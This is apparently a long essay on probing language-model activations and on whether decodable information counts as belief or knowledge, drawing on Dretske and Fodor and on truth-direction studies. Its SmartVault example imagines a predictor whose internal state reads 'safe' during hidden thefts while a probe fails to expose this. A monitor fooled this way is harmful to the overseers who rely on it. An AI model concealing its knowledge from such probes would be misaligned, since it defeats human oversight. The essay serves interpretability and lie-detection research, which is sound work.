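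A linear logistic probe turns the total w₁a + w₂b + c into a probability that the trapdoor is open, which is above one half when the total is positive. The totals for the four combinations are:

| a | b | Trapdoor | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | closed | c |
| 1 | 0 | open | w₁ + c |
| 0 | 1 | open | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 1 | closed | w₁ + w₂ + c |

Whatever the weights, the two "open" totals have the same sum as the two "closed" totals. Let m be a total's distance from zero, positive if the total is on the correct side and negative if it is on the wrong side. The four values of m then add up to zero. A logistic probe's surprise is always at least 1 − 0.72m bits, so its average surprise is at least 1 bit. The probe can achieve exactly 1 bit by always answering "fifty-fifty", but it doesn't need the activations to do that. The usable information is therefore 0 bits.

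Whether the probe beats chance depends on the score. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, the totals are −1, 1, 1 and 3, so the probe is on the correct side for three of the four combinations and its accuracy of 75% beats chance. But its average surprise is worse than chance, because it is most confident in the case it gets wrong.

Suppose a later layer computes p, so that one of its activations is 1 when the trapdoor is open and 0 when it is closed. A probe with a weight of 10 on that activation and a constant of −5 gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3% every time. It gains 0.99 bits, and larger weights bring the gain as close to 1 bit as we like. The mutual information was 1 bit in both layers, so only usable information reflects the computation the network did between them.

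### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even a simple probe can learn a good deal on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an earlier language model, and the 45 part-of-speech labels of a standard collection of English text. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising individual words and memorising the label for each.

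| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on meaningless ones. The probe with a hidden layer is the most accurate of the three on real parts of speech, but it does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence about ELMo. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented control tasks as a baseline for probes.

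Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorisation, because memorisation is a large part of knowing a language. They also see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes the answer. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but it matters a great deal whether the network or the probe did the memorising when we want to find out what the network knows.

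Another baseline is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word representations but replaced its sentence-processing layers with an untrained network. A linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. The scores are close partly because the probes had a lot of training data. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports that untrained networks fall far behind trained ones when the probe has fewer training examples.

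*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper compares BERT with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies on any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available in the representations of individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

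Similar problems affect methods that look for features without labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at once. In many settings, features from random and trained networks received similar interpretability scores.

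Trained networks often beat a strong baseline. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on Llama-2-7B accounted for 88% of the variation in both coordinates. Probes on fixed word vectors, with no processing beyond averaging the words in each name, accounted for 47% to 57%. Vectors for specific places, each trained on the text and links around that place's Wikipedia article, reached 79% on the places that had them, while Llama-2 reached about 90% on the same places. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations might also achieve. These results show that Llama-2 adds something to the word vectors, but not whether it has anything like a map.

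### Has the network done the work?

The baselines suggest a much better version of the sufficiency claim. Suppose a linear probe can recover p from the trained network, even on unseen inputs, but not from the input itself or from random copies of the network. The probe is too simple to have derived p, so the network must have done so. Training probably would not have produced such a convenient representation of p unless the network needed it. On this argument, easy decoding shows that the network has derived p, which is most of what knowing p requires.

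The comparison with random copies is essential because linear decoding can succeed without any learning. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the original numbers almost perfectly, as it could from a trained network.

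In the trapdoor example, adding a single unit to a and b is enough for a linear probe to recover p perfectly. The unit can be r = max(0, 0.3a + 0.8b − 0.5), whose weights are arbitrary and were not chosen with the trapdoor in mind. Then a + 3b − (20/3)r equals 1 when the trapdoor is open and 0 when it is closed.

Kutluozen and colleagues found that a reverse test, which predicts the activations from the original numbers rather than the numbers from the activations, better separates trained and random networks. The numbers accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in a random one. They warn that a high score doesn't establish that the numbers dominate the network's representation, though a low score is evidence against it.

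Random units are a much less plausible explanation when p is complicated. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a linear probe on a few thousand random units can decode only a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no properties of those combinations. If a probe recovers a difficult property from a trained network but not from copies with random weights, training almost certainly helped make that property decodable. The first half of the argument is therefore quite strong.

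Networks can represent information they don't need for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on a mixture of tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the word vectors the networks started with. When those vectors started out random, both figures dropped to about 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

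In an artificial version of the experiment, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance, though the accuracy was lower for smaller networks. A defender of the sufficiency claim can reply that the tense of a sentence and the presence of a letter are already in the input. The networks may have kept this information without having to compute it.

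But a fact can also become decodable as a by-product of computation that a model does for another purpose. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has to calculate when a guard will reach the front desk and when a lift will reach the basement, because a different camera will show each arrival. Both calculations are difficult, and each result ends up in its own activation. A linear probe can then classify whether the lift arrives first by subtracting one time from the other. The probe may fail on the input and on copies of the predictor with random weights, yet be right every time on the trained predictor. The predictor has done almost all the computation needed for the answer, but it may never have compared the two times.

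With 100 such times, a linear probe could decode which came first in each of 4,950 pairs, but it would be odd to say that the predictor had worked out every one. We might say that a person who knew two of the times implicitly knew which came first, because they could work it out if asked. The predictor could do the same only if the rest of the network can make the comparison. The probe's success is not evidence that the network can, because the probe does the subtraction itself. Finding out would require intervening on the activations.

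## What Dretske requires for belief and knowledge

Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, discusses a case much like that of the guard and the lift. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver trained monkeys to choose the larger of two rectangles, and they still chose the larger one when he changed the sizes. Chimpanzees can also learn to choose the middle-sized of three rectangles, but monkeys find this extremely hard. Dretske supposes that monkeys can't learn it at all. They can see that rectangle A is larger than B and that B is larger than C, so their visual experience contains the information that B is the middle-sized one. But he thinks they neither know nor believe that B is middle-sized, because they can't extract this information and respond to it.

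Dretske requires more for belief than having information. A believer must have a state that separates the information from everything else that comes with it. The state must have acquired this function through learning, and it must help control behaviour. Knowledge also requires that the information cause the belief.

### Digitalization

Someone who glances into a room may see 28 people, all in plain view, without coming to believe that there are 28. Dretske holds that the experience contained this information, but that the person had no time to count and so never extracted it. As evidence that people take in more than they extract, he cites George Sperling's experiments, in which people saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four. A marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone could still determine which ones they named, so information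 about the others must have remained available.

Dretske describes the difference with the words "analog" and "digital", which he uses in an unusual sense. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" conveys that fact in digital form. A photograph of the cup conveys it in analog form, because it also shows the cup's shape and roughly how much coffee there is. Digitalization converts a piece of information from analog to digital form.

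Dretske's main example is a speedometer that registers speeds from 0 to 99 in whole miles per hour. A converter turns the reading into one of four tones, so that a novice driver knows which gear to use. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries 6.64 bits of information about the speed, and each tone carries much less.

| Gear | Speeds (mph) | Information in the tone |
|---|---|---|
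| First | 0–14 | 2.74 bits |
| Second | 15–24 | 3.32 bits |
| Third | 25–49 | 2 bits |
| Fourth | 50–99 | 1 bit |

A tone carries 1.74 bits on average. The loss of information classifies the speeds for the driver, since 32 mph and 43 mph now produce the same tone. Dretske thinks a system recognises or classifies something only after it has lost information in this way, so a computer that only passed along what it received would not recognise anything.

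The trapdoor example shows the same step inside a network. When the first switch is up and the second is down, the early activations carry the information that the trapdoor is open, but in analog form, because they also show which switch is up. The later activation, which is 1 whenever the trapdoor is open, carries that information digitally.

A layer's activations as a whole may never digitalize information about the prompt. Under the conditions of the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, any two different prompts produce different activations at their last token, so those activations together discard no information about the prompt. If a language model does digitalize this information, it must do so in some part of its activations or in its choice of output.

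A linear probe discards information by reducing thousands of numbers to one total, so it is a converter like the one that produces the tones. Suppose a mechanic connects a buzzer to the speedometer and sets it to sound between 30 and 35 mph. The speedometer already carried the information that the speed was in that range, but the car's own converter never singled it out, and the fact that the buzzer works doesn't show that it did. A probe may likewise do the digitalizing itself, in which case any belief-like state that results is in the probe, not the network.

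But networks contain many converters of their own. A typical unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and applies a function to it, much as a probe does. If some unit's weights pick out nearly the same direction as the probe's, the network extracts the information without the probe. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether this happens, so one has to look at what the later layers do with the activations.

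### A role acquired in learning

Digitalization is not enough for belief. Dretske says in a note that the car with the tones neither sees nor knows how fast it is going. It cannot learn to single out a different range of speeds, and it can be wrong about the speed only relative to the purposes of the people who built it.

An account of belief must allow for error, and information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. He explains how false belief arises by comparing the mind with a map. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information. If a careless mapmaker puts the patch where there is dry land, it still means water, and the map is wrong. The ink can misrepresent the place because its meaning comes from its function, which it can fail to perform.

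Mapmakers give the ink on a map its function. Dretske argues that brain states, which nobody assigns a function, acquire theirs through learning. For example, a teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's mistakes until some internal state responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If an airplane later triggers that state and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the state developed to carry information about birds.

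Dretske's account of learning also has to explain why a belief is about one fact rather than another that always accompanies it. Whatever carries the information that a substance is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. But learning to recognise water does not make a child think about oxygen. Dretske's test is to show the child rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child does not respond to them, so the properties that cause the response are the ones that carry information about water.

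Television sets and voltmeters fail these conditions in different ways. A television carries a lot of information about a football match but passes it on without extracting any of it. A voltmeter's pointer does single out the voltage, but the instrument's makers gave it that job and the voltmeter did not learn it. Dretske grants that such devices have states with rudimentary content. He thinks the difference between them and us lies in how we process, encode and use information.

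Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can plausibly take the place of the child's lessons. The network starts with random weights, and after each batch of examples the procedure adjusts them slightly to reduce the errors in the network's outputs. But training corrects the SmartVault's predictor only on its predictions of camera footage, not on the diamond itself. A state that responds when the diamond is safe might have developed to indicate that the diamond is there, or only that the camera will show one. As with water and oxygen, we need cases in which one occurs without the other, such as hidden thefts, where the camera still shows a diamond after the real one is gone.

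The probe fits Dretske's description of the pupil better than the predictor does. A researcher trains it on labeled activations from plans that leave the diamond in place and plans that don't, correcting its errors until it can classify new activations. If the probe then outputs "safe" during a theft, the situation has been misrepresented, but not necessarily by the predictor.

### Recruitment as a cause of behaviour

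Beliefs, together with desires, guide what people do. Dretske made this the centre of his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose that an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F, and that a movement M benefits the animal when F holds. If the animal's rewards strengthen the connection from C to M, then learning, in Dretske's word, recruits C as a cause of M. Learning recruits C because C indicates F, and this gives C the function of indicating F. When C later occurs without F, the animal misrepresents its situation and still makes the movement. A thermostat's temperature sensor, by contrast, gets its function from the designer who connects it to the furnace.

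Gradient descent can do something very similar, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the fake diamond left behind in a hidden theft has a duller glint than the real one, and that the predictor has to predict the glint. Let h be an activation that is 1 in hidden thefts and 0 otherwise. The predictor gives a dull glint the probability

q = σ(wh + b),

where w is the weight on h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the glint turns out dull and 0 if it doesn't. If the loss is the surprise at the actual outcome (here with natural logarithms), each training example changes the weight by

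Δw = η(y − q)h,

where η is a small step size. When the diamond is safe, h is 0 and the weight stays as it is. In a theft, y is 1, so if w and b both start at zero, q is 0.5 and the weight rises by 0.5η. After many thefts, h strongly influences the prediction. If dull and bright glints had been equally common when h was 1, the increases and decreases would have roughly cancelled. So h came to influence the output because of what it was correlated with, which is the kind of explanation Dretske wanted.

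The 1988 condition therefore excludes some information that probes can decode. A probe could detect the irrelevant letter c in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained, but the task did not require the networks' answers to depend on it. A state that merely carried information about the letter would not have the function of indicating it. The probe's output has a function, but that output guides the researcher's behaviour rather than the network's.

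### Knowledge as belief caused by information

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information. To know that the diamond is in the vault, one must believe that it is there, and the information that it is there must cause or sustain that belief.

Dretske uses a coded knock to explain how information can cause an effect. You and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. When you hear it, you believe your friend has arrived. If the pattern caused your belief, you know your friend is there, because the pattern is the property of the knocking that carries this information. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have been at the door, you don't know your friend is there, even though your friend did arrive and give the signal. The same knocking may frighten away a fly, but the information doesn't cause this, since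 any knocks about as loud would have done the same.

The example applies to the predictor. Suppose it has a state that qualifies as the belief that the diamond is in the vault, and that this belief is true for a particular plan. If the state occurred because the planned actions leave the diamond where it is, in a way that makes its presence certain, the predictor knows that the diamond is there. But the state may instead have occurred because the camera will show a diamond, as it also would in a hidden theft. The predictor is then like someone who would open the door to any knock. A probe that reads this state correctly answers "safe" in both cases, so its output doesn't show whether the predictor knows that the diamond is there or only has a true belief.

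This definition doesn't require justification, as the traditional analysis does. Someone who can see that a bottle is half-full doesn't need reasons for believing that there is wine in it, and Dretske wanted frogs, rats and dogs to be capable of knowledge. A network could therefore know things without being able to give reasons. The definition also avoids the best-known counterexamples to the traditional analysis, which Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In these, a person draws a true conclusion from a false belief that they have good reason to hold. The definition avoids them because a person can't have the information that something is so if it is false, even when they are justified in believing it.

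The believer also doesn't have to be reliable in general. A gullible person will believe you if you say there are three elephants in your backyard, so their beliefs about elephants don't carry information about elephants. But if they go outside and see three elephants there, Dretske says they know it. For the same reason, a language model that accepts any falsehood in its prompt could still know many things on other occasions.

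Gullibility is a problem for anyone who looks for knowledge by training probes to predict the truth. An early state in the predictor might be right about all 1,000 SmartVault plans, while the later layers ignore it and use another, which indicates "safe" for the 900 safe outcomes and for 30 of the 40 hidden thefts. The second state is the better candidate for the predictor's belief, but training a probe for accuracy would favour the first, because the second is right about only 970 plans. For those 30 thefts, the probe would correctly output "gone" while the predictor believed that the diamond was safe, and a researcher who accepted the sufficiency claim would say that the predictor knew about the thefts.

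### Fodor's objections

Jerry Fodor criticized Dretske's appeal to learning in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, one of his objections is that there is no principled point at which learning ends. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle on a correct use, if they ever do. So it is hard to say which of their responses help fix what an internal state means and which are mistakes.

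This objection is much weaker against a network whose developers stop training it, because its weights stay fixed after the last step. *Covariance III*, a critique of Dretske's theory of representation, raises a related objection that is harder to answer. Dretske's original account requires the state to be a perfect indicator during the learning period, yet creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Trained networks usually make some errors too, so if only perfect indicators acquire a meaning, few activations may have one. Accepting states that only raise the probability of a fact would solve this, but it would give up the certainty that Dretske thought knowledge required.

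Fodor also objects that training doesn't settle what a student has learned. Suppose the student learns to recognise dogs, finishes the course, and then mistakes a fox for a dog. The fox would have triggered the same internal state if it had appeared just before the course ended. It then seems just as reasonable to say that the state means "dog or fox", in which case the student made no mistake. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem. The teacher's intention to teach the student about dogs doesn't solve it, because the theory is supposed to explain how any thought can be about dogs, including the teacher's.

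For the SmartVault, the unwelcome meaning would be "the diamond is safe, or someone has stolen it with a trick that never came up in training". A state with that meaning would still be true during the thefts that worry the owner, so a reporter could translate it faithfully and give no warning of them.

One reply is that a response counts as an error if the training procedure would have corrected it. The response to the fox is an error if it would have been corrected had a fox appeared in the last lesson. The predictor can be corrected without a teacher, by comparing its predictions with the actual camera footage. But this test distinguishes two meanings only if they would lead to different corrections. A theft that changes nothing the predictor has to predict would not lead to any correction, so the test can't distinguish "safe" from "safe or perfectly concealed".

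*Covariance III* examines another reply, which Dretske offered in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them downwards, away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. A bacterium from the southern hemisphere has its magnets reversed, so if someone moves it to the North Atlantic it swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thinks an organism this simple gives us no good reason to prefer the first description.

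Dretske then imagines an organism that also senses temperature, since surface water is usually warmer, and has a single internal state that changes the organism's direction in response to either sense. This state does not track the magnetic field alone or the temperature alone, but its triggers are all signs of where the oxygen-free water is. If the organism can learn to rely on new signs, a critic who insists that the state means "a change in the magnets or in the temperature sensor" has to keep revising that list, while all the signs still indicate the direction of oxygen-free water.

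This suggests a test for the predictor. In the glint example, the activation h might indicate a theft or merely a dull glint. Suppose h also responds when the pedestal becomes lighter or an alarm cable goes slack, and further training with a new sensor connects the new sign to h as well. Theft is what these signs have in common, so this would be much better evidence that h indicates theft than a probe's accuracy in cases where all thefts have the same sign.

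*Covariance III* accepts that Dretske has made some progress but denies that he has solved the disjunction problem. Suppose that both mice and shrews trigger a certain state. To say that the state's function is to indicate only mice, Dretske needs conditions under which shrews would not trigger it, and *Covariance III* argues that nobody can specify these without presupposing what the state means. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's 1988 attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks its failures point towards a better theory.

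Fodor's own solution also has problems. He proposed that a state means "dog" if foxes trigger it only because dogs do, while dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not dogs trigger it. The objection is easy to see in neural networks, where a researcher can set any activation to any value. No theory of this kind is generally accepted.

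These objections don't support the sufficiency claim. Fodor and the other critics accept that a theory of belief has to allow for error, but they doubt that what Dretske adds to information is enough to allow for it. If they are right, belief requires even more than he thought.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) compare research on language models with five conditions philosophers have placed on mental representation. They conclude that the models meet all five, including the two closest to Dretske's theory: carrying information about the world, and having acquired this capacity through some process of selection.

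Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence on information comes from the model trained on Othello moves. Probes on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. They also describe how a probe might do this even if the model didn't represent the board. If the activations preserved the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello from its own training and work out the position from the list. They reject this explanation because changing the activations changed the model's moves in the expected way.

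On selection, they argue that gradient descent is enough like evolution for us to say what a model's weights are for. Weights that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. They think it is irrelevant that mutations are random and gradient descent is not, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of success and failure in pursuing it.

This is a good reason to think that networks can have states with functions, but it doesn't show that a particular decodable state has the function of indicating a particular fact. Trained weights also produce the activations that preserve an irrelevant letter. For each state, we still need evidence that training preserved or strengthened its influence because of what it indicated.

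Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief. They hold that nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations. The behaviour of language models in games suggests that they may have such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. They acknowledge that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a greater degree.

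In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman reaches a similar conclusion about representation by a different argument. He argues that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto represents the city's streets to someone who navigates by it, but not to someone who can use it only to soak up spilled milk. Yetman concludes that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models.

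None of Yetman's four conditions requires a learned function, and he deliberately leaves out any requirement that the state be able to misrepresent. He points out that a map showing Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly would serve a driver who used only the highways as well as a perfect map would. So accuracy and error do not by themselves explain success and failure. He also observes that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. Dretske could reply that knowledge is a kind of belief, and that beliefs must be able to be false even if the ones that count as knowledge are all true. Yetman need not dispute this, because he takes no position on whether language models' representations are beliefs or knowledge.

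Yetman says that a probe can decode information that the network cannot exploit. He compares this to a scavenger hunt, where the fact that a clever person can follow the clues does not show that you could. He recommends small linear probes because a large network can learn anything that such a probe can, just as you can presumably follow any clues that a child can. He concludes that if a carefully chosen probe of this kind succeeds, the network can exploit the information.

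This inference isn't justified for a network that has finished training. The predictor could have learned to subtract the guard's arrival time from the lift's, but it may be unable to do so with its present weights. Yetman himself says that testing for exploitability is likely to involve altering the state and checking whether behaviour related to the feature changes appropriately.

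## Truth directions learned from labelled statements

Dretske suggested finding out which of two properties a child has learned to recognise by presenting one without the other. Researchers have run much the same test on language models since 2023. They train a probe on statements they know to be true or false, which gives them a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. They then test this direction on statements where truth no longer correlates with the properties that accompanied it in training.

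### Finding a direction

The researcher starts with a list of short statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", about half of them true. The model processes each statement separately, and the researcher records its activations at one layer and one token. This token is usually the last word or the full stop, because most current language models read from left to right, so only the activations at the end of a statement can reflect all of it.

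There are two common ways to turn these activations into a direction. One is logistic regression, which trains a linear probe σ(w · h + b) on the activations h by adjusting w and b until the correct labels are as unsurprising as possible. The weights w then give the direction. The other method takes the average activations of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for the false ones, μ⁻:

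θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two can disagree. For an example with only two activations, suppose that truth moves them by τ(1, 0), where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while the statement's length moves both of them by s. Then h = τ(1, 0) + s(1, 1), and three lengths give six statements:

| Length | True statement | False statement |
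|---|---|---|
| short (s = −2) | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |
| medium (s = 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| long (s = 2) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |

The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ is (2, 0), which matches how the activations move when a statement changes from false to true. But θ misclassifies two of the six statements, because the long false statement has a higher first activation than the short true one. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the effect of length and classifies all six correctly. But moving a statement's activations along this direction changes the length feature as well as truth.

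For new statements from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference of means, θ, by multiplying it by Σ⁻¹, where Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. With a little noise added to the example, this gives very nearly (1, −1). They prove that the correction matches logistic regression when the activations of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same Σ. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe and reports that logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate, the difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse.

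### New topics and negations

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well. The text after "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to describe this as a misconception, whereas the text after a true statement is more likely to move on to the other planets. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by substituting a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34.

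Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not identify a single truth direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. At the best layer, it was right 71% of the time on Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama-2-7B. The same classifier trained on BERT's activations reached only 54%, which makes it unlikely that the statements could be classified from their wording alone.

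The results were much weaker on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7b. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer, and the classifier rated about 70% of the statements true when only about half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the classifier was labelling any plausible sentence as true. Using some labelled examples to set a stricter threshold raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%.

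Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model, and tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the last layer, it correctly classified 83% of the scientific facts but only 41% of their negations. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would get a negation wrong whenever it got the original sentence right, so it would score about 17% on the negations. The classifier seems to have responded more often to whether the original sentence was true than to whether its negation was.

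Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. The training data thus included the unnegated version of every test statement and many examples of negation, but the probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much beyond it.

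### A second direction

This failure could mean that the model has no general representation of truth, or that the training statements were too alike for a probe to isolate it. Marks and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models on simpler and cleaner statements. Probes trained on number comparisons, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish-to-English translations in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. Shared vocabulary does not easily explain this result. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of baselines for probes, reports that a classifier given only the words and short phrases in the statements gets 49% on the same transfer, against 97% for the published probes.

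The same wording-only baseline scores 0% when the training data contains only "larger than" statements and the test data only "smaller than" statements. Whenever "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" is true, the version with "smaller" is false, so a classifier that has learned to label statements true when the first number is large is always wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scores 7%, hardly better than the baseline, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scores 55%. Marks and Tegmark attribute such failures to features that correlate positively with truth in one data set and negatively in another. Training on statements together with their opposites removes the advantage of using these features.

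Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe negation with a simple model. They write the activations for a statement as approximately

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for that kind of statement, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The direction t_P does so for ordinary statements and points the other way for negations.

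A difference of means computed from ordinary statements alone points along t_G + t_P. Applied to a negated statement, after subtracting μ, it gives the total

(t_G + t_P) · (τt_G − τt_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe therefore works on negations if t_G is longer than t_P and is reliably wrong if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, it can do no better than chance.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama-3-8B from statements on six topics, each in ordinary and negated form. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 across ordinary and negated statements together. On topics left out of training, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for ordinary statements and close to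 0 for negated ones. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement may reveal more. After they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. That probe failed on other topics, so the activations also contain features that correlate with truth on only one topic. High accuracy within one topic is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the general direction.

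The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements about cities almost perfectly ranked new true statements above false ones, but until layer 10 it almost perfectly ranked their false negations above the true ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and t_G explained more than t_P in later layers. These results agree with the formula and suggest that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's processing.

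It doesn't fully explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because their probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, all close to the output. The failures may come more from the model than from the probe, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which studied models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, proposes. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transfer better in larger models. But Levinstein and Herrmann's model was larger than the one Bürger and colleagues succeeded with, so size can't be the only factor.

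### Harder facts and different prompts

A model can answer questions about cities mostly by recall, but the SmartVault's predictor has to work out what a plan will do. Poulis and colleagues therefore compared recalled facts with facts that take several steps to work out. One task was to determine whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country, and others used arithmetic with one, two or three operations.

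Truth became decodable much later in the network for counting and arithmetic than for simple facts. Probes trained on one-step sums transferred well to statements about cities, ranking them with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, but did much worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on a counting task with two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the harder task with five. A probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82, so the activations did contain usable information about the answer, in a form the two-city probe could not decode.

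For three-step sums, even a probe trained on that task did badly in at least one setting. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models' own answers, so we can't tell whether the models failed to do the sums or represented the results in a way that a linear probe misses. They also probed only the final token, and the largest model they tested had 9 billion parameters.

Probes for the correctness of answers have similar problems. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three sets of questions, using 50 labelled questions from each. The sets were school science, a biology exam and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In two of three models,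 all the similarities were between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction helped with exam questions but failed on TruthfulQA.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that a direction's accuracy depends heavily on which activations are compared to compute it. They subtracted the activations for a question with no answer from those for the same question with its correct answer, and got a very consistent direction. But using it to choose among possible answers in Gemma-2-2B gave the right one only 28% of the time, against 67% for a direction computed by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. The first direction mostly represented whether any answer was present, right or wrong.

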